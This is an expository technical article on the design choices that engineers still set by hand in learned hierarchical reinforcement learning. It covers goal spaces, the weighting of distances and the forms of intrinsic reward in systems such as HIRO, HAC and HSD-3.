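# Hand-set design choices in learned hierarchical reinforcement learning

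## What a learned hierarchy learns and what its designer still sets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits this policy into at least two levels. A higher level decides every so often what to attempt next, and a lower level picks the primitive actions (motor torques, joystick moves) to carry out the attempt. A flat agent uses a single policy to choose a primitive action at every step.

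A learned hierarchy is appealing partly because the agent might find its own intermediate goals, so no engineer has to write them down. How much the agent can find on its own depends on what the engineer still has to set.

### Rewards, and the labour of writing them

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi must pick up a passenger from one of four marked squares and deliver them to a destination, which is also one of the marked squares. There are 500 states, each defined by the taxi's square, the passenger's location and the destination. The taxi has six actions: four moves, a pickup and a putdown. The reward is −1 for each action, +20 for a delivery and −10 for an illegal pickup or putdown. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it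 follows its policy. Most systems also use a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its weight and one 500 steps ahead keeps less than 1%.

The taxi agent receives a reward signal after every move, but many tasks have sparse rewards, where almost every step returns nothing. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) studied the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs down ladders and crosses a room before earning 100 points for a key and another 300 for a door. The standard flat agent of the time, the deep Q-network, scored 0 because it almost never reached a reward.

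The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which adds intermediate feedback. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", and rewarded it at every step with the negative of its straight-line distance to the target. This reward can mislead. The test target lies behind a wall, 16 units from the start, and the corridor first leads away from it until the distance is nearly 23, so an agent that greedily followed the reward would stay where it was.

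*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes these as two ends of a trade-off: rewards that are easy to optimise but only loosely tied to what the designer wants, and rewards that match the designer's intent but are too sparse to learn from. Designers look for something in between by proposing a reward, training a policy, watching what it does and revising the reward, and each revision requires another training run. Experts also get rewards wrong. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on learned driving and judged that 13 of them shaped the reward. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Such shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and the designer may notice only the faster learning. Even choosing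 among finished rewards is hard enough that *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed a metric to help and tried it with 11 practitioners.

The problem persists despite better tools. *A Bird's-Eye View* also examined the walking and crawling rewards in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters (two of the paper's authors) found all nine unnatural. A robot scripted to hop along facing backward scored about as well.

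### The two-level loop

In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, the higher level issues subgoals, which are targets that the lower level pursues for a limited time. Four terms are enough to describe it. The goal space is the set of variables, with their ranges, that the higher level can use to specify a subgoal. The goal representation f maps an observation to a point in that space. The distance function D measures how far apart two such points are. The subgoal interval c is the number of environment steps between consecutive higher-level decisions.

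1. The higher level observes the state and outputs a subgoal g.
2. The lower level observes both the state and g, and outputs a primitive action.
3. The environment moves to a new state s′ and returns the environment reward, the one that defines the task.
4. The agent computes an intrinsic reward for its own lower level, r = −D(f(s′), g), which is highest when the new state matches the subgoal. The lower level trains on this number.
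5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until c steps have passed. The higher level then receives the sum of the environment rewards from those c steps, trains on it as if the whole stretch had been one action, and picks a new subgoal.

In this basic form, the lower level never receives the task's reward. It learns to reach whatever point the higher level gives it, and the higher level has to learn which points are worth reaching. HIRO, the system of Nachum and colleagues, follows this pattern, but its subgoals are offsets from the current state ("four units further along x"). After every step, a fixed formula subtracts the movement just made from the offset, so the target stays in place. In HIRO, f keeps the robot's positional readings and D is Euclidean distance.

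The other common form replaces subgoals with options. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), defines an option as a skill with three parts: a rule for where it may start, a policy of its own, and a termination function β that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An agent with K options runs a similar loop.

1. The higher level observes the state and picks one of the K options that may start there.
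2. That option's policy chooses a primitive action.
3. In the new state the option stops with probability β. If it does not stop, it acts again.
4. When it stops, the higher level receives the discounted sum of the environment rewards earned along the way, trains on it and picks again.

The higher level thus chooses among K options, whereas a goal-conditioned agent would choose a point in a space. Some methods give each option its own intrinsic reward. The option-critic, a 2017 architecture that learns its options together with the higher level, by contrast trains both on the environment reward alone and needs neither f nor D. Designers often simplify the other parts of an option, for instance by letting it start in any state or forcing it to stop after a maximum number of steps.

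### Hierarchies that people write, and hierarchies that learn

Dietterich's MAXQ is the clearest case of a hand-designed hierarchy. For the taxi, the programmer divides the job into Get (fetch the passenger), Put (deliver the passenger) and Navigate(t) (drive to marked square t), all under a Root that stands for the whole task. For each subtask, the programmer also specifies a test for when it is over, the actions and subtasks it may call, and a pseudo-reward that grades the states in which it can end. For example, Get may call Navigate and Pickup, while Navigate may call only the four moves.

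Given the programmer's hierarchy, the learning algorithm finds a policy for every subtask. It estimates the value of calling a in state s while working on subtask i as Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a), where V is the reward expected during a and C is the reward expected afterwards while completing i. The hierarchy helps because each part can ignore most of the state. For example, the values for Navigate need not depend on whether a passenger is aboard. With simplifications like this one, MAXQ learned much faster than flat Q-learning in Dietterich's experiments.

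Dietterich acknowledges that a badly chosen hierarchy can exclude the best policy. The programmer also has to guess how desirable each end state of a subtask is, and careless guesses produce subtasks that are each solved well but combine into a poor overall policy. Dietterich expected the field to develop as belief networks had, with experts first supplying the structure and algorithms later learning it from data. He hoped that later research would automate most of the programmer's work.

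Kulkarni and colleagues automated some of the design in 2016. Their system, h-DQN, learns both levels with deep networks that read raw pixels, and no one specifies the order of its subgoals. But those subgoals are objects on the screen (the key, the doors, the ladders), and the candidates come from an object detector the team built. The lower level receives an intrinsic reward when the player's character reaches the chosen object, and the team also chose reaching as the relation to reward. After about 2.3 million steps of practice on the lower level and another 2 million with both levels learning, the agent collected around 400 points per episode, the combined value of the key and the door. It learned which object to head for and how to get there, but its designers had decided that the subgoals would be objects, and they listed automatic object discovery among the features the system still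 lacked. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tried to automate this discovery for the same game. Its method picks out candidate locations by assuming that edges in the image suggest objects and that objects make good first subgoals.

Learned hierarchies promise considerable benefits. In another of the ant's tasks, a movable block stands between the robot and its target. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block to where it permanently obstructs the path, so it has to go round to the left and push the block aside first. A MAXQ programmer would have to foresee this and write subtasks for it, whereas HIRO has no subtask for either step. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents HIRO as free of hand-designed goal spaces and reports a 92% success rate on the task. Klissarov and colleagues list wider benefits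 that a hierarchy can bring. An agent that commits to a course for many steps explores further than one that wavers at each step. Credit for a late reward has to pass back through only a handful of decisions instead of hundreds, and a skill learned on one task may be useful on the next.

In the same survey, Klissarov and colleagues caution that discovering a hierarchy can take more data and computation than a flat agent would need to solve the task outright. The extra data and computation have to be offset by reusing the hierarchy or by drawing on knowledge that somebody already had. They also find it still unclear, after three decades of work, what counts as good structure. If nobody can say in general which subgoals are good, a system that learns subgoals must get its working definition of "good" from somewhere, and the designer's settings are the obvious place to look.

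### What stays with the engineer

The table lists the settings that the designer still chooses when subgoals or options are learned. No single system has all of them, because f, D and c belong to goal-conditioned hierarchies, while K and the stopping rules belong to options. Each example comes from HIRO or h-DQN unless otherwise noted in its row.

| Setting | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
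| Environment reward and episode length | What the task is, and how often the higher level gets a useful signal | HIRO's maze: minus the distance to the target, 500 steps |
| Observations for each level | What each level can react to | HIRO: joint positions and speeds, the time, the target's location |
| Goal representation f | Which aspects of the world a subgoal can mention | HIRO: positional readings; h-DQN: detected objects |
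| Range of the goal space | How far away a subgoal may lie | HIRO: ±10 in x and y, ±0.5 in height |
| Distance D and its weights | Which near misses count as close | HIRO: Euclidean |
| Form of the intrinsic reward | What the lower level learns to do | h-DQN: positive on reaching the object |
| Subgoal interval c | How often the higher level decides, and how long the lower level has | A fixed number of steps |
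| Number of options K | How many distinct skills the higher level can choose from | 6 in a rival method that Nachum and colleagues ran |
| Start and stop rules | Where a skill may begin and when control returns | Start anywhere; stop after a maximum number of steps |
| Discount at each level | How far ahead each level looks | HIRO: 0.99 for both |
| Training schedule | Whether the lower level has settled before the higher level learns to use it | h-DQN: lower level first, then both |
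| Treatment of old experience | Whether the higher level can learn from records of a lower level that has since changed | HIRO: swaps in the best of 10 candidate subgoals |
| Exploration at each level | How widely each level experiments | HIRO: Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1.0 |
| Reward scaling | The size of each level's learning signal | HIRO: 1.0 for the lower level, 0.1 for the higher |
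| Learning rates, network sizes, memory | Speed and stability of training | HIRO: policy learning rate 0.0001 |
| Prompts, where a language model takes part | Which subgoals or reward terms the model proposes | A task description in plain words |

Some of the settings in the table interact, such as the discount and the subgoal length. HIRO uses a discount of 0.99 at both levels, but the lower level applies it every step and the higher level applies it once per subgoal, which lasts c steps. The higher level's effective horizon is therefore c times as long.

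A long list of hand-set choices proves little by itself, since a flat agent also has a learning rate and a discount. The settings that matter for the promise of learned hierarchies are hand specifications, in which a person builds task-relevant knowledge into the agent instead of leaving the agent to learn it. Three questions help distinguish a hand specification from an ordinary hyperparameter.

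1. Does the setting encode knowledge of the task?
2. Does changing it change which behaviours the agent can learn, as opposed to how quickly it learns them?
3. Did someone choose it with the test task in view?

HIRO's learning rate of 0.0001 contains no information about mazes or legs. The rate affects what the agent ends up doing, since one that is far too high can wreck training and one that is far too low can use up the budget before the agent learns anything useful. But it doesn't select a particular behaviour, so nobody could double it to make an ant push blocks instead of walking round them. The rate was chosen with the test in view if it won a sweep on the test maze, but not if it was a default copied from earlier work. Papers don't always report which happened. Even a sweep on the test maze passes on little knowledge, because picking the best of five learning rates conveys only a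 little over two bits.

A goal space that consists of the robot's x and y coordinates encodes the knowledge that the task depends on where the body is, and that subgoals don't need to specify posture, speed or the position of any block. It also limits what the higher level can request. No subgoal in x and y can distinguish an ant on its feet from an ant on its back at the same spot, and the intrinsic reward is the same for both. The ant may well learn to stay upright, because walking requires it, but the higher level could not set subgoals for a task that consisted of holding a pose. The maze test counts a run as a success if the ant ends within 5 units of the target, measured in x and y, so the score uses the same two variables as the goal space.

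x and y seem to suit almost any navigation task, so the designer has encoded a family of tasks rather than one particular maze. This makes the choice more reusable, but the agent still did not learn it.

Several rows of the table fall between these two cases. A subgoal interval, for example, is defined without reference to a maze or target, but choosing it involves an assumption about how far this particular robot can get in c steps. If the interval is too short for the range of the goal space, the lower level may never reach one subgoal before it is given the next.

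## Which variables count as a goal, and how they are weighted

HIRO's higher level sets subgoals as desired changes in fifteen numbers. Three give the position of the ant's torso (x, y and height), four encode its orientation, and eight are joint angles, two for each leg. Subgoals cannot include the ant's other observations, such as its velocities. Nachum and colleagues concede that some variables, such as the robot's position, make more natural goals than others. They kept all the positional readings anyway, so that HIRO would carry over to new problems "without any manual design of goal spaces, primitives, or controllable dimensions".

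HIRO's goal space is still a selection, because it keeps positions and drops velocities, although nobody told HIRO that x and y matter more than ankles, and the same recipe could be applied to another robot's positional readings. Five months later, *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018), from the same group, described HIRO's goal space as a subset of the observations, "pre-determined" for that use, in contrast to a new baseline that used the whole raw observation. On the ant tasks, that baseline performed far worse than an oracle goal space of x and y alone, so leaving variables out appears to help a good deal. In principle the full observation loses no information, but it gives the higher level more to specify. If the observations are images, for example, the higher level has to output a target image.

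### What HIRO's ranges do to the distance

The goal includes all fifteen numbers but doesn't weight them equally. The higher level is a neural network whose outputs need a scale, and Nachum and colleagues set that scale by hand for each variable. The limits are 10 for x and y, 0.5 for height, and 1 for each orientation number, while the joint limits come from the robot's model file. Nachum and colleagues call the ranges approximate and don't derive them. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021), which reran HIRO as part of a wider study of goal spaces, lists all fifteen limits and gives 0.5 and 0.3 for the two joints in each leg.

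HIRO's straight-line distance weights all fifteen goal variables equally, so a variable with a wide range can contribute far more to it than one with a narrow range. Suppose the higher level drew each number uniformly from its range. A number drawn this way between −R and R has an average square of R²/3. The variable x has a limit of 10 and therefore contributes 100/3, or about 33, to the expected squared distance when the ant receives the subgoal. A joint with a limit of 0.3 contributes 0.03. The total for all fifteen is 205.61/3, or about 68.5.

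| Variables | How many | Limit on the requested change | Share of the expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 2 | ±10 | 97.3% |
| Torso orientation | 4 | ±1 | 1.9% |
| Joint angles | 8 | ±0.5 or ±0.3 | 0.7% |
| Height | 1 | ±0.5 | 0.1% |

These shares are calculated from the published limits, not measured in the trained agent. A trained higher level doesn't draw its subgoals uniformly, and the shares change as the ant moves. Suppose a subgoal lies 8 units straight ahead, all eight joints are off by 0.3 and everything else already matches. The distance is √(64 + 0.72), or about 8.04. Walking one unit forward reduces it by 0.99, while correcting all the joints reduces it by 0.04. Half a unit from the subgoal, correcting the joints reduces the distance by 0.48, while walking the last half unit reduces it by 0.14. Posture therefore counts in HIRO mainly once the ant has nearly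 arrived, and how often that happens depends on how far it can walk in one subgoal interval.

The limits also determine which subgoals the higher level can set. The maze's blocks are 8 units wide, so a limit of 10 lets a subgoal land a little beyond the next block. It is unclear whether anyone chose 10 with the maze in mind. The same limits affect the ten candidate subgoals that HIRO considers when it corrects old experience. Eight of the ten come from a Gaussian whose standard deviation is half of each variable's limit, or 5 units in x and 0.15 for the joints with the smallest limits.

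By the tests in the previous section, this looks like a hand specification, since it favours tasks in which the robot has to get somewhere. It is easy to miss because the main text describes a goal space that doesn't distinguish between the torso's position and the joints, and the ranges are in an appendix on network structure. In separate comparisons, Nachum and colleagues dropped the correction for old experience, trained the lower level in advance, removed the hierarchy, and replaced the raw readings with a learned embedding, which made almost no progress. None of these comparisons changed the ranges.

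### HIRO with the weighting removed

In an appendix, *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* tests HIRO on the ant maze with each variable's error divided by its limit before the distance is computed. Under the same uniform draw as before, each of the fifteen variables has an equal share of the expected squared distance, and the combined share of x and y drops from 97% to 13%. Only the weighting changes, so the higher level can still set the same subgoals.

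With the division in place, HIRO reached only the nearest of three test targets, at (16, 0), the first corner of the corridor. The appendix's running text attributes this failure to the runs without normalisation, but the figure caption attributes it to the runs with normalisation. The caption must be right, because it fits the argument and because Nachum and colleagues had reported 99% success at the far end of the maze with the original reward.

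A plausible explanation is that the lower level earns more intrinsic reward by standing still in roughly the requested pose than by walking. After the division, one unit of travel changes an error term by 0.1, as does a change of 0.03 radians (less than two degrees) in one of the tighter joint angles. Walking swings the joints much further than that at every stride, so the lower level loses a lot of reward for posture in exchange for a small gain in position.

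The result comes from three random seeds. Besides reweighting the variables, the division shrinks the reward, since the typical starting distance falls from about 8.3 to about 2.2. A run with the original reward scaled down would have been a useful control. Scale alone seems unlikely to explain such a selective failure, but the experiment can't rule it out.

The team then repeated the test on the method from *Near-Optimal Representation Learning*, which learns its goal representation. Restricting the learned function's input to HIRO's fifteen readings did not hurt performance. When the team divided those readings by their limits, the agent reached none of the test targets, again over three seeds. The team also had to change the higher level's output range and exploration noise to match, so this comparison is less clean than the first. Still, it suggests that the learned function had found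 x and y partly because they were the largest numbers in its input, and so the method still depended on the units someone had chosen.

### Thirty-one goal spaces and seven tasks

Weighting goals towards position matters more when many tasks depend on other variables. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* argues that position seems to be what nearly every task needs only because the field tests on navigation. Work on discovering skills for simulated robots mostly assumes that a skill should move the robot's centre of mass. Some methods make this assumption explicit by sorting skills according to where the robot ends up. HIRO and its successor make it implicitly, because position contributes heavily to the reward.

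To test the assumption, the team built seven tasks for simulated two-legged robots. In five of them, the robot must get through a course of hurdles, low bars, alternating hurdles and bars, stairs or gaps, and it earns a point for each obstacle it passes. In GoalWall, it earns one point for kicking a ball into a round target on a wall. In PoleBalance, it earns a point for every step that a pole on top of its body stays up. If the robot falls over, it loses a point and the episode ends.

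The main robot, the Walker, moves in a vertical plane. The team described its configuration with five features: distance travelled, torso height, torso tilt, and the position of each foot relative to the body. Any non-empty subset of these features can serve as a goal space, so there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 options. Choosing a subset is a coarser form of weighting than HIRO's ranges, because each feature counts either fully or not at all.

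The team first trained the lower level in an empty world with no task and no environment reward. In each episode, the program drew one of the 31 goal spaces and a random target in it. The reward for each step was the amount it shortened the distance to that target, with all features scaled to run from −1 to 1. This stage took about three days on two graphics processors. For each of the 31 goal spaces, the team then trained a new higher level on each task for 5 million steps, keeping the goal space fixed.

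No goal space was best on all seven tasks. Torso features alone (travel, height and tilt) worked well on most tasks, but poorly on Gaps and GoalWall. GoalWall, a kicking task, needed control of the feet, and even then only a few runs came close to a perfect score. With all five features, the agent made some progress on every task, but a smaller set usually worked better.

Finding the best goal space for each task this way would take about 430 processor-days. There are 217 pairs of goal space and task, and one run of each took about two days on one graphics processor. HSD-3 instead adds a third level. The top level picks one of the 31 goal spaces, the middle level picks a target within it, and the pre-trained lower level tries to reach the target. The agent makes both choices again every five steps (every step in PoleBalance), so it can change goal spaces during an episode. On the stairs,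 it climbed mainly by controlling the torso's travel and height, then switched to controlling the right foot on the way down.

The table gives each method's return on the Walker after 7.5 million steps, averaged over nine seeds. The flat agent and HIRO trained without the practice stage. The HIRO variant used all five features as its goal space.

| Task | Flat agent | HIRO variant | All five features | Best single goal space | HSD-3 |
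|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdles | 2.2 | 0.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| Limbo (low bars) | −0.1 | 0.9 | 11.0 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| Hurdles and bars | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Stairs | 5.0 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| Gaps | 0.1 | −0.1 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 15.1 |
| GoalWall | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| PoleBalance | 866.8 | 23.8 | 789.5 | 868.2 | 876.0 |

The HIRO column is hard to interpret. The variant's goal space doesn't favour position, and it failed on tasks where position isn't enough, which would fit the maze result. But it also had to learn to walk from very sparse rewards, and the flat agent failed on most of the same tasks. The team took the column as evidence for pre-training, which seems the safer interpretation.

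The fourth and fifth columns differ less than "no single best goal space" suggests. After the lower level had practised, using all five features did not reduce performance on Hurdles and reduced it by about 15% on the mixed course. Performance was slightly better on Gaps, but results there vary so much between seeds that the order means little. The difference on GoalWall, 0.4 against 0.5, is also well within the noise, since about half the runs in both columns never scored. A poor subset can ruin a run, as the torso features did on GoalWall, so keeping all five features is much less harmful than choosing badly, at least on this robot and with features this well chosen.

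For the second robot, a humanoid with 21 joints, the best goal space again differed between tasks. A goal space with all the features was the best single choice for Hurdles and Stairs. On the low bars, however, the useful goal spaces controlled travel and leaning, and an agent that controlled all the features never discovered the lean. None of the hierarchical agents made much progress on Gaps or GoalWall.

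### What HSD-3 still takes as given

HSD-3 removes the need to pick one goal space for each task by choosing from five features that the team constructed by hand. The paper describes these features and their scaling as the prior knowledge that goes into pre-training. It acknowledges "significant priors" for the humanoid, because the features cover only a small part of what such a body can do. None of them describes the hands, for instance, so no subgoal could specify reaching for something.

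The team set the range for each of the Walker's features by training ordinary flat agents with hand-written, shaped rewards and recording the values that came up. HSD-3 then learns its skills within those ranges, without any task reward. This reliance on hand-written rewards is modest, since the ranges describe the robot and don't have to be redone for each task, but a reader wouldn't expect it from the phrase "unsupervised pre-training". Pre-training also includes a posture rule, which ends a practice episode with a penalty if the Walker's torso drops below 0.9 metres or tilts too far.

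According to the paper's appendix, a flat agent does well on the five obstacle courses if it gets a simple shaped reward for moving forward. These tasks are hard because their rewards are sparse, which the team chose in order to test exploration. An engineer who only wanted the Walker to clear hurdles could use one line of reward instead of five hand-picked features, their ranges and several days of pre-training. The case for the hierarchy is stronger if the same skills serve many tasks, and in GoalWall and PoleBalance, where the task isn't to move forward.

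### One useless dimension

The Walker results concern goal spaces made of sensible variables. A different failure appears when a goal space contains something irrelevant to the task. In *Hierarchical Policy Learning is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019) took a goal space known to work and degraded it in controlled ways. In their two tasks, a simulated robot arm either moved its gripper to a random point or picked up an object and put it down at a random point. The original goal space consisted of the x, y and z coordinates.

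They compared a single policy with Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC). The single policy receives the task's goal directly and learns with hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts as successful attempts at reaching wherever the arm ended up. HAC adds a higher level that issues subgoals to such a policy. It counts a subgoal as reached when the distance to it falls below a threshold, so its designer has to choose a success test as well as a goal space, and neither choice is always obvious. In a pendulum swing-up task, HAC's success test used a box around the goal, with its size set by hand, and a limit on velocity.

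Dwiel and colleagues degraded the goal space in three ways, separately and in every combination. They rotated the axes by 45 degrees so that each new coordinate mixed two old ones, added a little random noise, or appended a fourth number that was always zero. They chose these defects because a learned goal space might have them too. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress observations into a few numbers, tends to mix the underlying variables and may leave some of its numbers unused. For each combination of agent and goal space, they ran 100 trials on the reaching task and 20 on pick-and-place.

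Rotation made no difference to either agent. Researchers had often supposed that a good representation should give each underlying variable its own axis, but this is apparently unnecessary for setting subgoals in a straight-line distance. The noise slowed the single policy somewhat and had a negligible effect on HAC.

HAC converged after 10 epochs without the constant zero but had not converged after 100 with it, even though a value that never changes contains no information. The single policy learned equally well with or without it.

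Dwiel and colleagues traced the problem to the higher level. The arm's fourth reading is always zero, but the higher level can set its subgoal to any value within the range and has to learn that only values near zero make sense. The single policy avoids this problem because its goals come from the task, which always sets the fourth number to zero. To check, they removed the extra number from the higher level's own goal and left it only in the subgoals it issues. HAC still failed in all ten trials, as expected if the problem lies in choosing subgoals.

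HAC already had two remedies for a milder version of this difficulty. One penalises the higher level for setting subgoals that the lower level can't reach. The other, hindsight actions, replaces the subgoal in the higher level's records with what the lower level achieved. Dwiel and colleagues implemented both, but HAC still did not converge with the extra dimension.

The size of the effect is a little puzzling. In the paper, each number in a subgoal has a range of ±0.1, and getting within 0.1 of the subgoal counts as success. If the extra number had the same range, it could never put a subgoal out of reach by itself. It would use up part of the tolerance, so a request for 0.08 in the useless dimension would leave a margin of 0.06 for x, y and z instead of 0.1. That would make the lower level's job harder, but it hardly seems enough to turn 10 epochs into more than 100. Perhaps the tighter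 margin and the higher level's search for usable subgoals make each other worse early in training, when the lower level still misses most targets, but the experiments don't establish whether this is the cause.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond HAC. The workshop paper covers one algorithm and one robot arm in fairly easy tasks. HIRO rewards its lower level by distance instead of by a pass-or-fail test, so getting closer in x, y and z would still raise the reward even with a constant extra dimension. None of these studies tested HIRO with such a dimension.

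A related problem appeared in the Walker's practice stage. The team measured how reliably the lower level could reach random targets, and reliability fell as the number of features in the goal space grew. This was partly because more things had to be right at once, and partly because of the shape of the goal space. The points a foot can reach form roughly a half-moon, but the program drew targets from a rectangle around it, so some targets were impossible to reach. Combining features increased the share of impossible targets. Setting a range for each variable defines a box, which rarely matches the positions a body can reach, so the higher level has to learn which goals are reachable.

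### Ant mazes in 2025 and 2026

All of these experiments date from 2021 or earlier, but ant mazes are still widely used, and recent papers still define success in them by position. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) keeps HIRO's distance reward, test target and success radius of 5 units. It adds a sparse version in which the ant earns a point only within 1 unit of its target. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) also uses a success radius of 5 units in five ant mazes. *S3* (2026), which proposes a way to choose more stable subgoals, uses HIRO's maze, push and fall tasks and gives the maze's goal in workspace coordinates.

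*Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its mazes from OGBench, a newer benchmark in which the ant's state has 29 numbers. An episode ends in success when the ant comes within 0.5 units of the goal in the x-y plane. This threshold is ten times stricter than HIRO's, but the other 27 numbers still don't affect success.

A method can be scored on position without setting its subgoals as positions. The agent in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), for example, produces a chain of subgoals in a learned code. When the researchers later translated the codes into coordinates, the farthest subgoal in a chain sometimes fell inside a wall, while the nearest was consistently somewhere the ant could go. They also ran a version in which the ant sees images and has to work out its location from the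 colours of the floor and the layout of the walls, without being given its x and y coordinates.

Position therefore remains the standard goal for the task, but is only one of several options for subgoals. It is harder to tell how common the other options have become, partly because of where papers record the choice. *Strict Subgoal Execution* lists each environment's goal space in a table, alongside the observation space, action space and reward. The choice is more visible there than in an appendix on network structure, but the table also presents the goal space as a property of the benchmark, which researchers adopt along with the maze and have no particular reason to vary.

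When an agent learns from recorded data, the data can also emphasise position. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* uses a dataset for OGBench's giant maze in which a noisy expert walks to one randomly chosen goal after another for about a million steps. An agent trained on this dataset needs no ±10 range to favour travel over posture, because the expert travels throughout the recording.

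## How the lower level is rewarded and corrected

The goal space determines which goals the higher level can set, but a designer still has to write a formula for the lower level's intrinsic reward, which is the credit it gets for coming close, arriving late or heading the right way. The alternative is to omit this reward, as the option-critic does by training its options on the environment reward alone. Nachum and colleagues extended the option-critic to continuous actions and tried several variants on their ant tasks, but none performed reasonably well. They thought the missing intrinsic reward was the main reason, since it is difficult to learn to walk from the task's reward alone.

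### Distance, threshold and direction

After every step, HIRO's lower level receives the reward

r = −‖s + g − s′‖₂

where s and s′ are the robot's positional readings before and after the step, and g is the offset it still has to cover. The reward is zero if the robot matches the subgoal exactly, and it falls by one for each unit of distance. Nachum and colleagues like this form because the lower level gets useful feedback immediately, before it has learned to reach any subgoal. The formula has no coefficient of its own apart from the reward scale, but it still depends on the designer's choice of distance, variables and ranges.

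HAC uses a success test instead. Levy, Platt and Saenko, in *Hierarchical Actor-Critic*, give each level the reward

r = 0 if D(f(s′), g) ≤ ε, and r = −1 otherwise

and a limit of T actions in which to succeed. The designer sets both the threshold ε and the limit T. A robot that stops just outside ε earns no more than one that walks away, so the lower level learns nothing from a near miss. HAC compensates by relabelling failures through hindsight experience replay. Levy and colleagues give the example of an agent that has ten subgoals with ten actions each and misses all of them. After the 100 actions, the algorithm treats every tenth state as if it had been the subgoal. The higher level then has a record of ten subgoals that led to the final state, and the lower level has ten successful attempts. Levy and colleagues say this is a key reason why HAC doesn't need manually engineered rewards.

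Relabelling was less useful in HIRO. Nachum and colleagues tried giving the lower level's old experience randomly chosen subgoals, and the agent learned faster at first but soon levelled off. They suspected that the lower level had to practise almost any subgoal, including many the higher level would never set. Relabelling may also have added less because HIRO's distance reward already gives feedback on failed attempts.

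FeUdal Networks (FuN), a 2017 system by Vezhnevets and colleagues, rewards direction. Its higher level outputs a direction g in a learned space, and the lower level's intrinsic reward at step t is

rᵗ = (1/c) Σ cos(zₜ − zₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), summed over i = 1 to c

where z is the agent's position in the learned space and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Each term is 1 if the agent has moved exactly as requested, 0 if it has moved at right angles and −1 if it has gone the opposite way. The lower level trains on the environment reward plus α times this intrinsic reward. At α = 0, it has no incentive to follow the higher level, while a very large α makes the task's own reward negligible. The designer therefore sets α as well as c and the size of the learned space.

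Nachum and colleagues tested FuN's direction reward by using it in HIRO in place of the distance reward. The modified agent did much worse than HIRO on the maze, push and fall tasks. However, they had designed the rest of HIRO around a distance reward, and they had to reimplement FuN's components because no official code was available. The comparison shows that the form of the reward matters a great deal in HIRO, but it is weaker evidence of how well FuN's reward works in FuN.

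### One subgoal under different rewards

The form of the reward can change the best behaviour even when the subgoal stays the same. Suppose a robot on a grid stands directly west of a wall, and its subgoal is two squares to the east, just behind the wall. The way round is three squares north, two east and three south. The subgoal lasts eight steps, and the lower level tries to maximise the plain sum of its rewards over those steps.

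If the robot stands still, its distance to the subgoal is 2 at every step, so the distance reward adds up to −16. If it goes round the wall, its distances are 2.24, 2.83, 3.61, 3.16, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the reward adds up to −17.8. Standing still is the best policy under this reward, because every square on the robot's side of the wall is at least 2 away from the subgoal and only this route round the wall arrives in time. With the threshold reward and ε = 0.5, standing still earns −8 and going round earns −7, so the robot should go round.

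| Reward | Standing still | Going round | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus distance, subgoal lasts 8 steps | −16 | −17.8 | Standing still |
| Minus distance, subgoal lasts 9 steps | −18 | −17.8 | Going round |
| Threshold of 0.5, 8 steps | −8 | −7 | Going round |
| Threshold of 2, 8 steps | 0 | −5 | Standing still |

The constants in a reward matter as much as its form. With a ninth step, the distance reward also favours going round, because a robot that has reached the subgoal loses nothing in that step. With a success threshold of 2, the robot counts as successful before it moves. A direction reward measured from the starting square would give the full amount for any square due east, even one far beyond the subgoal.

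A good higher level would avoid the trap by first sending the robot to the end of the wall. It would have to learn to do this, and how much it has to learn depends on the reward the designer gave the lower level. The threshold reward has the opposite weakness. Going round the wall is the best policy, but a lower level that has never reached its goal has had no reward to guide it there, and it may need a lot of random movement or relabelled experience before it learns the route.

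### A bonus for arriving or a penalty for each step

A success test can give the lower level a bonus of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, or use HAC's penalty of −1 for each step before arrival. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (de Vries, Moerland and Plaat, 2022) compares the two. In theory, both rewards rank behaviours in the same order, apart from the effect of time limits. If the agent arrives at step n and the discount is γ, the bonus is worth γⁿ⁻¹ and the penalties add up to −(1 − γⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − γ), which is an increasing linear function of the bonus's value.

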